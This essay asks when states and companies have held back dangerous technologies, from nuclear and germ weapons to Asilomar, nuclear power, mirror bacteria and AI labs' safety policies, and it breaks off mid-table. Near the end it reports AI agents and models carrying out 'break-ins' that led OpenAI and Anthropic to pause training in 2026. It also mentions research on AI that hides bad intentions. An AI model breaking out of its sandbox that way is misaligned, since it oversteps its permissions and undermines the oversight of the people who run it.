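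In a 2017 survey, the political scientist Philipp Bleek found that 31 countries had at least explored building nuclear weapons. Seventeen started a weapons programme, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. So about two-thirds of these countries never got the bomb, including Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan.

Some of these countries had little choice. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and United Nations inspectors dismantled what remained of Iraq's nuclear programme after the country's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq is therefore not an example of restraint.

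### South Africa's six bombs

The tenth country on Bleek's list is South Africa, the only one that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. (Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited theirs from the Soviet Union.) South Africa completed six bombs in the 1980s and had begun a seventh. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, had them dismantled and told parliament about them only afterwards, in March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the records and the uranium.

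South Africa's white government had built its nuclear bombs when it was isolated abroad and fighting in Angola, where the Soviet Union supported a large Cuban force. By 1989, the Cubans had agreed to leave and the Cold War was ending. Giving up the bombs was also likely to make the country more respectable. Many observers suspect the government also gave them up because it expected to lose power to the African National Congress and did not want to leave it a nuclear arsenal.

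"Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them," Donald Trump said in November 2026, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons in a couple of years, but none of its neighbours had any, and its six bombs were useless against its most serious opponents, who lived in its own townships. This fits the conditional version of technological determinism, since South Africa disarmed when the bombs' advantage had almost disappeared.

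### Why most countries stayed out

Alliances are probably the main reason the richest non-nuclear countries have no bombs of their own. West Germany and Japan could have built them, and both had nuclear-armed enemies nearby, but the United States promised to defend them, so American bombs served as a substitute. Many individual states had a substitute for nuclear weapons, although Barnett and colleagues are right that humanity as a whole had none.

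An ally can also threaten to leave. In the 1970s, the United States warned South Korea that it would reconsider the whole relationship if the nuclear weapons programme continued, and in 1988 it made Taiwan shut down a reactor that could have produced plutonium for bombs. But alliances can't fully explain which states built nuclear weapons, since Britain and France built them despite having an American guarantee, while Sweden and Switzerland gave up the idea without one.

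Another explanation is that the materials are hard to get. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and few countries sold the equipment to make them. After India's test in 1974, the main suppliers agreed on common export rules. These rules slowed poorer countries down, but the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Scarcity does not explain why advanced countries held back, since SIPRI notes that every state with a civilian nuclear industry can produce these materials. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France.

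The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear states and obliges its other members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. Hardly any member has gone on to build a bomb, partly because countries intent on having one had good reason not to sign. The treaty probably had the most effect on undecided countries, which were more willing to refrain when they could see their neighbours refraining too, as in the stag hunt of game theory.

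The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo also grew up around nuclear weapons. Her evidence mainly concerns their use. No state has used one in war since 1945, even when its opponent could not retaliate in kind. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan without using them. Prudence could explain some of this, because using the bomb might have drawn in another nuclear power or encouraged more countries to acquire one. But a purely competitive account would not predict eighty years without their use.

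### Whether this refutes the argument

Sweden is a good candidate for a counterexample to the strong version of technological determinism. It had the scientists, the reactors and a serious research programme for nuclear weapons, its military leaders wanted them, and the Soviet Union lay across the Baltic. In the 1960s, its governments decided against building them. Sweden lost no territory afterwards. Although it stayed outside NATO until 2024, its planners quietly expected Western help in a war.

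Egypt also never built a bomb, although it fought a nuclear-armed Israel in 1973, and it later regained the Sinai by treaty. Egypt had far less technical ability than Sweden, so it is harder to say how much of its restraint was a choice. Still, its experience shows that a state can recover lost territory from a nuclear-armed rival without building nuclear weapons itself.

Ukraine's experience, by contrast, has led many governments to conclude that giving up nuclear weapons leaves a country vulnerable. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its soil in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. It is not certain that keeping the warheads would have protected Ukraine, because it never had full control of them and would have lost Western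 support when it badly needed money.

These cases are enough to reject the strong version as a claim about every state, but they do much less to undermine it as a claim about the leading powers. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each built the bomb at least partly because they feared that a rival would have it alone. Every state strong enough to do without a protector has acquired the bomb. After arming themselves, the great powers worked quite hard to keep the weapon from others, using security guarantees, export controls, threats and a treaty that let them keep their own arsenals.

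A defender of the competition argument could say that nuclear restraint is something strong states imposed on weaker ones. That is partly true, but the two strongest powers also limited themselves. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, and SIPRI estimates that it had 12,187 in January 2026. The remaining warheads could still destroy any country, and nine nuclear-armed states may endanger everyone nearly as much as twenty-five would. But with fewer nuclear-armed states, fewer quarrels can turn nuclear, and people who hope to limit a technology would usually count that as a success.

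### The germ weapons that America gave up

On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its germ weapons, which it had been developing since the Second World War, and confine its research to defence. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics, which could endanger the United States as well as its enemies.

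His government also had more selfish reasons. Germs act slowly, and a change in the wind can carry them back to the army that released them. They are also cheap, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that the United States had nothing to gain by showing poorer countries how to kill a city's population without an expensive nuclear programme. The United States already had nuclear weapons as a substitute. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the country would reply with them if anybody used germs against it.

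Some people at the time thought the germ weapons Nixon gave up had military value. Large trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could infect people across a very wide area, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive programme.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned this decision into a general ban on developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections, so the convention has none. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

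The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to do civilian work on vaccines and drugs. Ken Alibek, one of its deputy directors, emigrated to the United States in 1992 and estimated that the whole programme employed some 60,000 people at its height. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and built plants that could make many tonnes of agent in wartime. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Other countries learned how large the programme was only after another senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

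Rivalry only partly explains the Soviet decision. Some officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, a kind of mistake that inspections are meant to prevent. But Soviet biologists had also found that they could get money for genetics, a field that Stalin's government had wrecked, by promising new weapons.

The United States went without germ weapons for twenty years while the Soviet Union, its main enemy, built the largest programme in history, and it lost nothing as a result. It accused the Soviet Union of cheating from about 1980 but did not restart its own work. This is some of the best evidence against the strong version of technological determinism. The conditional version is consistent with this case, because American leaders had nuclear weapons to fall back on and did not know the scale of the Soviet programme.

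The convention now has 190 members, according to SIPRI, but it still has no inspection system. Members began drafting text for a stronger agreement in 2025 but ended the year in procedural deadlock.

### Gas, submarines and lasers

Bans on chemical weapons failed at first. At The Hague in 1899, the European powers promised not to use shells whose purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915, German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders, which the promise did not cover, and Britain used gas at Loos five months later. This fits the competition argument almost perfectly, because one side quickly copied the other's advantage despite a ban and considerable disgust.

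Limits on submarines failed even faster. In the 1930s, the main naval powers agreed that a submarine had to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, but a submarine that surfaces to do this is easy to destroy. Germany dropped the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

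The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let states keep stocks, and many did. Germany and Britain both had large supplies in the Second World War but did not use them on each other's armies, partly because each expected retaliation and partly because troops with masks could keep fighting. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against people who could not respond in kind. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. The ban held best between equally matched states, so at least some of the restraint usually credited to law came from fear of retaliation.

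The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further. It banned possession and set up an organisation to inspect factories and watch stocks being destroyed. It has 193 members, and by 2023 they had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. SIPRI calls it one of the most successful disarmament treaties, but also reports that Syria joined in 2013, declared its weapons, and then used chemical weapons several times from 2014 onwards. In 2025, inspectors confirmed that a riot-control agent was present on battlefields in Ukraine, and some states alleged that chemical weapons had been used in Sudan.

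States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. By the early 1990s, the United States was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was offering a laser weapon for export. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against such weapons, and in October 1995 governments agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled its system the same month.

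The ban on blinding lasers has held without inspections. The armed forces gave up little by accepting it. They may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily, and a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot that person instead. Barnett and colleagues could fairly attribute this case to the availability of substitutes.

### Restraint since 2022

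Russia's invasion of Ukraine has put several of these limits under more pressure than they had faced in decades. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in December 2025, and Finland and Poland, which had given notice that summer, followed in early 2026. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had then destroyed about a million mines.

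All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Russia never joined either treaty. They had given up mines when an invasion seemed unlikely and wanted them back once the risk seemed greater. As with Japan's guns, their choices changed with the danger from outside.

Norway, like Finland, borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the landmine treaty. Its border is short and lies in the far north, so mines may be worth less to it than to Finland. Even so, the pressure left room for different decisions, and the great majority of members remain in the treaty. The treaty also bars a state at war from leaving until the war is over. Ukraine tried to get around this in 2025 by announcing that it would suspend its membership, which the treaty does not provide for.

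New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It restricted each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed on-site inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Садитесь, тройка!* that Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits temporarily, but that the United States did not want to restrict itself while China was building up its forces. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the arms-control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks, but Kang reports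 no concrete agreement.

Nuclear limits that suited the United States and Russia became harder to keep as China grew stronger. The United States says any new deal must include China. China, which has 620 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, says those two should cut first. Both positions are reasonable from each government's point of view.

The long fall in the number of warheads may also be ending. The total fell in 2025 only because the United States and Russia were still dismantling retired warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the number available for military use rose by roughly 130 in a year. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop disclosing its size.

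States without nuclear weapons have seen that they can be attacked. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States attacked nuclear sites in Iran, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to prevent it from building a bomb. The attacks ended the IAEA's continuous monitoring there, which made it harder to know whether Iran was building one. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) quotes the institute's director, Karim Haggag, on the influential people who now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. He thinks recent events give reason to doubt them, since India and Pakistan fought each other even though both have nuclear weapons.

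### What made restraint last

The cases differ in how much the weapon was worth to those who gave it up, and in whether anyone could check.

| Weapon | Value to the states that held back | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, outside the nine | High for some, but an ally's weapons often served instead | Inspection of nuclear materials | Mostly held |
| US and Russian long-range warheads | High | On-site inspection until 2020 | Treaty expired in 2026 |
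| Germ weapons | Doubtful for a nuclear power | None | US complied, Soviet Union cheated |
| Chemical weapons | Low against protected troops | Inspection of factories and stocks | Declared stocks gone, some use continues |
| Blinding lasers | Low | None | Held so far |
| Landmines | High again near Russia after 2022 | Mostly members' own reports | Five neighbours left |

Low military value and good verification can partly substitute for each other. Suppose a state gains 10 points from secretly keeping a weapon if nobody finds out, and loses 40 if it is exposed. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below 20%. If the weapon is worth only 1 point, that threshold falls to about 2%, so even gossip and the occasional defector may be enough to deter cheating. If the state suspects that its rival is cheating and now values the weapon at 60, the threshold rises to 60%. A treaty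 without inspections can therefore work well for blinding lasers but badly for any weapon that a frightened government strongly wants.

Verification does not remove a state's reasons for wanting a weapon, though. The Baltic states left the landmine treaty openly, with six months' notice, because they thought they needed mines.

Restraint is also easier when few countries can supply the essential parts. Enriching uranium takes large plants and specialised equipment, which governments can monitor. Biological weapons need much less, and SIPRI warns that advances in AI, synthetic biology and laboratory automation are making work on them faster and more accessible. These advances would weaken a convention that relied on the difficulty of the science.

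A protecting ally seems to matter most for the weapons that states want most. It is also the least secure of these supports, because the protected state has to believe the ally will defend it. Finland and Sweden were once non-aligned supporters of nuclear disarmament, but Tytti Erästö of SIPRI told the German broadcaster DW that their nuclear policies have changed drastically since 2022 and their entry into NATO. France now suggests that it might station nuclear weapons in other European countries. Arrangements like these may keep the number of nuclear states at nine, but they depend on an ally having the bomb, so they can't help the strongest powers give it up.

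## Civil technologies that were refused, slowed or redirected

People have banned, delayed or ignored many civil technologies that apparently could have made money. This is surprising because a company that refuses a profitable technology, unlike a country that refuses a weapon, has no ally to protect it from its rivals, so economic competition should be quite effective at forcing adoption.

### Collecting the cases

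Grace, who doubts that AI development has the payoffs of an arms race, listed about ten kinds of valuable technology that seemed to her much less advanced or less used than they could be, because of worries about safety or ethics. They include fracking, nuclear energy and recreational drugs. In her most striking example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. She concluded that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

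She also mentions penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, when bacterial illnesses were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. This is good evidence that a huge need is not enough to produce a technology quickly. It is weak evidence about restraint, though, because nobody had refused penicillin.

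Grace's colleagues at AI Impacts set a stricter test in their *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because it would harm other people. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then picked promising ones to study. Cases collected this way can show that people sometimes resist such temptations, but not how often. The lists of simultaneous inventions have the same limitation.

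Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more analysis. He is right to be careful, since one of his published examples, the Tokugawa ban on firearms, never took place.

AI Impacts has investigated three cases so far: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1–10 billion. Challenge trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives.

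Those benefits go to the world as a whole, however, and it isn't clear who would have profited from them, which Korzekwa thinks is the biggest reason to doubt these cases. Pfizer would have sold roughly the same number of doses if it had started selling them a month earlier, so it had little incentive to do so. To tell restraint from lack of demand, it helps to ask whether anyone who stood to profit tried to go ahead, and whether the technology did well where people didn't object to it.

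Who decides also matters. Challenge trials need approval from ethics boards, whose members can expect blame if a volunteer dies but little credit if a vaccine arrives early. Such a board has no competitors, so it can hold back companies that do. This may cause harm, as the strep A ban probably did, because the delayed technology may be protective.

### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the controversy over its safety to Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. She planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists were alarmed, and she dropped the plan.

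In July 1974, Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, into DNA that copies itself. Scientists seem to have complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with rules in February 1975. The main rule, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, was that the containment around an experiment should match its estimated risk as closely as possible. The lawyer Alexander Capron, who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that the scientists there were mostly excited about the research to come.

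The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into conditions for its grants in 1976, just as several teams began trying to make bacteria produce insulin. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that the first team to succeed could expect lucrative drug contracts and probably a Nobel Prize, and that some observers suspected teams of taking shortcuts. Their suspicion was reasonable, because in 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They repeated the work with a certified carrier and announced the result in May without mentioning the breach.

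The city of Cambridge had suspended the riskier experiments for several months, and in 1978 Harvard's team took its work on the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England that had strong enough containment. Its samples were contaminated, and it ended up with rat insulin. Genentech, a small start-up, built the human gene chemically, so its work fell largely outside the NIH rules. Its bacteria made human insulin in August 1978. *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) notes that Genentech had no income at the time. The company licensed the process to Eli Lilly for royalties, and the drug went on sale after regulators approved it in 1982.

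So the leading laboratories put off some exciting experiments for seven months and worked somewhat more slowly for a few years after that. One rival, an American company, gained from the rules by finding a way round them, and the United States went on to dominate the biotechnology industry. The hazards turned out to be smaller than Berg had feared, so the NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union used the same genetics in its secret germ weapons programme. According to Distillations, when Berg was asked on television in 1977 whether he had been right to call for the pause, he said that it had been right for its time and place, but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again.

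The case shows that fierce competitors will accept a pause if it is short and ends in rules that let them carry on. It provides much less evidence about whether they would give up a technology permanently.

### Cloning and heritable gene editing

Lack of demand seems to have held back human cloning more than restraint has. Nobody has shown that they have cloned a human, although Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries ban human cloning, but hardly anyone would pay for a genetic copy of a person, and infertile couples have better options. The sheep, Dolly, was also the only lamb born from 277 attempts, a failure rate that few parents or doctors would tolerate.

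Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants inherit, has more obvious buyers. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy and none that expressly allowed it. Grace finds it notable that countries hold back without an agreement between them, even though editing would make them more competitive.

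Editing human embryos might give a country an advantage over its rivals, but not soon. Children edited this year would start work in about twenty years, and traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, which nobody can yet edit safely. For most diseases caused by a single gene, couples can already create several embryos and choose an unaffected one. A government that bans editing therefore gives up very little that a rival could use against it within any politician's career. Embryo editing does not meet two conditions of the conditional version of the competition argument, that the advantage be large and that it come quickly.

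Privately funded companies are now testing the ban. In 2025, a San Francisco company called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding for research on editing embryos. The Wall Street Journal reported that its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, announced similar plans. Preventive said it would not start a pregnancy until research had shown the method was safe. In May that year, three organisations representing the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year moratorium.

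Since 2015, Congress has barred American regulators from considering trials of heritable embryo editing, so a company that wanted to run one soon would have to find a more permissive country. If children born from a trial there were healthy, parents elsewhere might put far more pressure on their governments to allow the procedure than foreign rivalry ever has.

### Nuclear power

There has been real demand for nuclear power, but countries with similar technology have treated it very differently. The physicist Jeffrey Heninger compares several of these countries in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). France got about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had shut all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided on a final phase-out in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and closed its last reactors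 in April 2023.

Heninger uses a study of Germany by Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha. They estimated that closing half of the country's reactors cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. Against this, Germany avoided nuclear waste and accident risks worth about $0.2 billion. On these figures it was a bad bargain, but economic competition would hardly have punished it. Rivals can exploit only the higher operating costs, which came to about 0.04% of German national income. The deaths and the warming don't make German factories any less competitive. (The sum would be larger after 2022, when Germany lost most of its Russian gas.)

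Heninger's American estimate depends heavily on which fuel nuclear power would replace. The United States uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. He supposes that reactors replace coal for a fifth of this, or 800 terawatt-hours, and that under friendlier rules they would be $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour. That would save $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, so the switch would also prevent around 20,000 deaths. If the reactors replaced gas instead, they would save hardly any money and around 2,000 lives. American utilities mostly replaced coal with gas, so they probably felt much less temptation to build reactors than the coal figures suggest.

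People still dispute whether Americans refused nuclear power or found it too expensive. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* blames cost. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in support of new reactors and replies that the country made them needlessly expensive by treating each as a unique project, while France and South Korea repeated the same designs. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and Heninger attributes this largely to safety rules that kept changing during construction. But costs have risen since 1970 in nearly every country in his data except South Korea, so American regulation can't be the whole explanation.

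The nuclear industry also missed its own promises on cost and construction time. The Cato Institute says that designers in the 2000s offered reactors for at most $2,000 per kilowatt, built in 48 months. At that price, the two reactors completed at Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $4.5 billion before finance charges. They cost more than $30 billion including finance charges and took about ten years to build.

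Korzekwa adds that restraint can cause high costs as well as result from them. Builders usually lower their costs and improve their work with practice, which a country loses when it stops building reactors. Opposition in the 1970s may therefore have made nuclear power uncompetitive decades later, even for people who no longer objected to it.

Rivalry is now leading some governments to return to nuclear power. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes renewed interest in reactors to technology companies that need power for AI, though it warns that delays and overruns have ended such hopes before. Italy, which went without nuclear power for more than thirty years, is among the countries with new nuclear plans.

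### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in the journal Science asked researchers not to try to make mirror-image bacteria and funders not to pay for such work. Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like gloves, and life uses only one of the two. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, for example. A mirror-image bacterium would have the opposite forms throughout. The scientists warned that it might infect people, animals and plants largely undetected by their immune systems, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it.

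Some of the 38 had been working towards this themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota abandoned her project on mirror cells. She and the others gave up the chance of a major scientific achievement and perhaps a cheap way to make mirror-image drugs, which last longer in the body because its enzymes can't easily break them down. Chemists can already make small mirror molecules without bacteria, so the drug industry loses little for now.

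The scientists thought that mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away, so no rival has had a chance to gain from them. That makes this a weak test of restraint, but large, shared dangers like this one matter most to the competition argument. In the earlier example of ten states, a state adopted a technology for a gain of 3 points because it bore only 1 of the 10 points of damage. If the damage were 1,000 points, its share would be 100, and even a selfish state would refuse. A shared danger can therefore restrain rivals without a treaty if it is large enough and they believe in it.

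Decisions about the steps in between are harder. A mirror-image ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would help drug makers but also bring a mirror bacterium closer. A laboratory could have good commercial reasons to build the ribosome without wanting to build the bacterium.

### Changing the order

Besides refusing dangerous technologies, people can try to develop protective ones first, a policy called differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, including Dafoe, developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which distinguishes technologies that make a dangerous one safer, technologies that defend people against it, and substitutes that do the same job with less risk.

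Dafoe's example of the first is the seat belt, which he told 80,000 Hours somebody could have invented before the car. He may be right, but the main obstacle was getting people to wear it. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and American law required belts in new cars from 1968. Yet in the early 1980s, only about one American driver in seven wore one. Most began to do so after states made it compulsory, so a belt invented earlier might have gone unused for longer.

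Vaccines are a better example of a head start. After the respiratory disease MERS appeared in 2012, researchers learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. When Chinese scientists published the covid virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna used that work to design its vaccine within days.

Solar power is the substitute that people most often cite. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. After *n* doublings, a panel that first cost *C* costs about

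*C* × 0.8^*n*.

Ten doublings of production, a thousandfold increase, cut the price by 89%. Somebody has to buy the expensive panels first, and Japan and Germany subsidised them long before they could compete with coal. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the average cost of electricity from large new solar plants fell from $417 per megawatt-hour in 2010 to $43 in 2024. By 2020, the investment bank Lazard estimated the cost of American solar power at $29–42 per megawatt-hour, compared with $65–159 for coal, although such figures leave out the cost of supplying power at night.

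Germany's effort to redirect energy technology towards solar power did benefit a rival. German households paid for much of the early solar market through their electricity bills, but by 2022 Chinese firms held more than 80% of every stage of panel manufacturing. Competition between manufacturers also brought prices down faster, which helped the safer technology spread once subsidies had created a market.

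### Dafoe's doubts

Dafoe considers differential development very important but hard to do. A planner who wants to redirect a technology must first find two workable paths. Investors pay well to know even one workable next step, so the planner should be suspicious if choosing between two seems easy. The planner must also foresee where each path leads, including the later technologies that branch off it.

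A good choice may change little if companies would have made it anyway for commercial reasons. Dafoe's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers worried about safety developed much of it. But companies can't sell an assistant that ignores its users' wishes, so Dafoe suggests that without those researchers the method might have arrived about two years later than it did. Wiblin raised a worse possibility, that the method was meant to make AI safe but sped up its development by making it useful.

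Two years may matter a lot, though, if the protection has to arrive before the danger. If a danger arrives in year 9 and the market would supply the protection in year 10, speeding it up by two years puts it in place a year before the danger. Dafoe advises looking for safety work that the market would not do *in time*. He mentions AI systems that could hide bad intentions, a problem that companies might have little reason to solve for today's products.

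### When early choices last

A brief effort to redirect a technology is most useful if the new direction then sustains itself, and economists disagree about how often this happens. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that the standard keyboard survives because of accidents in the 1870s. Typists learned the layout their employers had, and employers kept buying it because typists knew it. A supposedly faster layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936 was never widely adopted.

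W. Brian Arthur gave the idea a mathematical form in 1989. To illustrate, suppose half of all buyers value machine A at 10 and machine B at 8, and the other half value them the other way round. Each earlier sale of a machine adds 0.1 to its value, because repairs and advice become easier to find. Buyers arrive in random order. At first they all choose their own favourite, but once one machine is more than 20 sales ahead, everybody prefers it and nobody buys the other again. This happens after about 440 buyers on average, and which machine wins depends on chance. If each sale of B added 0.2 to its value instead, everyone would eventually be better off with B, but an early run of buyers who prefer A could still lock them into A.

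In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. The main evidence for Dvorak's rival keyboard was a wartime US Navy study in which Dvorak had probably been involved, and a government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists to use it. They also argued that if a better product is worth more than the cost of switching, its owner can profit by offering discounts or free training until people switch. They therefore expected bad choices that people could have avoided at the time to be rare.

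They seem to be right about keyboards. Their general argument is weaker when a technology mainly harms outsiders, because nobody can charge all the people who would have breathed cleaner air. It also works badly when the alternative is still expensive and takes years of practice to become cheap, as solar power did.

Nuclear reactors meet both conditions. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that water-cooled designs became dominant because the US Navy had chosen them for submarines, which gave them a long lead in experience over designs that might have suited power stations better. The Navy chose the design because of military rivalry, but civil industry kept it for reasons that had little to do with war. Even France dropped its own gas-cooled reactors for water-cooled ones around 1969.

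Electric cars show the limits of such a lead. They sold well in American cities around 1900, then lost to petrol cars. Some historians blame fashion, since buyers thought petrol cars more manly, but batteries were also heavy and slow to charge. Wiblin suggested that with early investment, electric cars might have succeeded five or ten years sooner. Petrol cars had the support of filling stations, factories and trained mechanics built up over a century, but they still began to lose market share once lithium batteries became cheap.

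## AI companies when safety and competition conflict

The leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. A rival can therefore exploit a pause almost immediately, so if economic competition can force anyone to adopt a dangerous technology, it should force these companies. Many of their leaders also say publicly that AI could be catastrophic. Since 2025, the companies have loosened some of their safety rules because of competition, but they have also slowed some of their work because of the danger.

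### Safety rules with exceptions for competition

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once pledged not to release AI above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures. Amodei hoped this would push competitors to do the same, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies.

In April 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, added an exception to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The company may now adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours (2026) paraphrases this as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", but the policy is stricter. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last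 condition is easier to meet than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the danger. This is the same reasoning as "somebody else will do it anyway".

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is very close to the conditional version of the competition argument, in which a group can safely hold back only if its rivals can't soon take advantage of its restraint.

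In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make it possible to slow down later, but they don't ask any company to slow down now. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

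These people know the companies well, so their testimony has some weight. But blaming competition is also comfortable for anyone who helps set the pace, because it shifts responsibility away from their own decisions. The written exceptions have a similar weakness. They show that the companies expected strict rules to put them at too great a disadvantage against rivals, but a company with no rivals might also have wanted looser rules.

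### Five pauses and delays

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work five times between July and November 2026.

| What the company held back | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of its latest models, from July | A break-in by its agents, and signs that its next model was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks, and until 28 August for one large run |
| Anthropic: some training and hacking tests, in the summer | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks for the riskier training |
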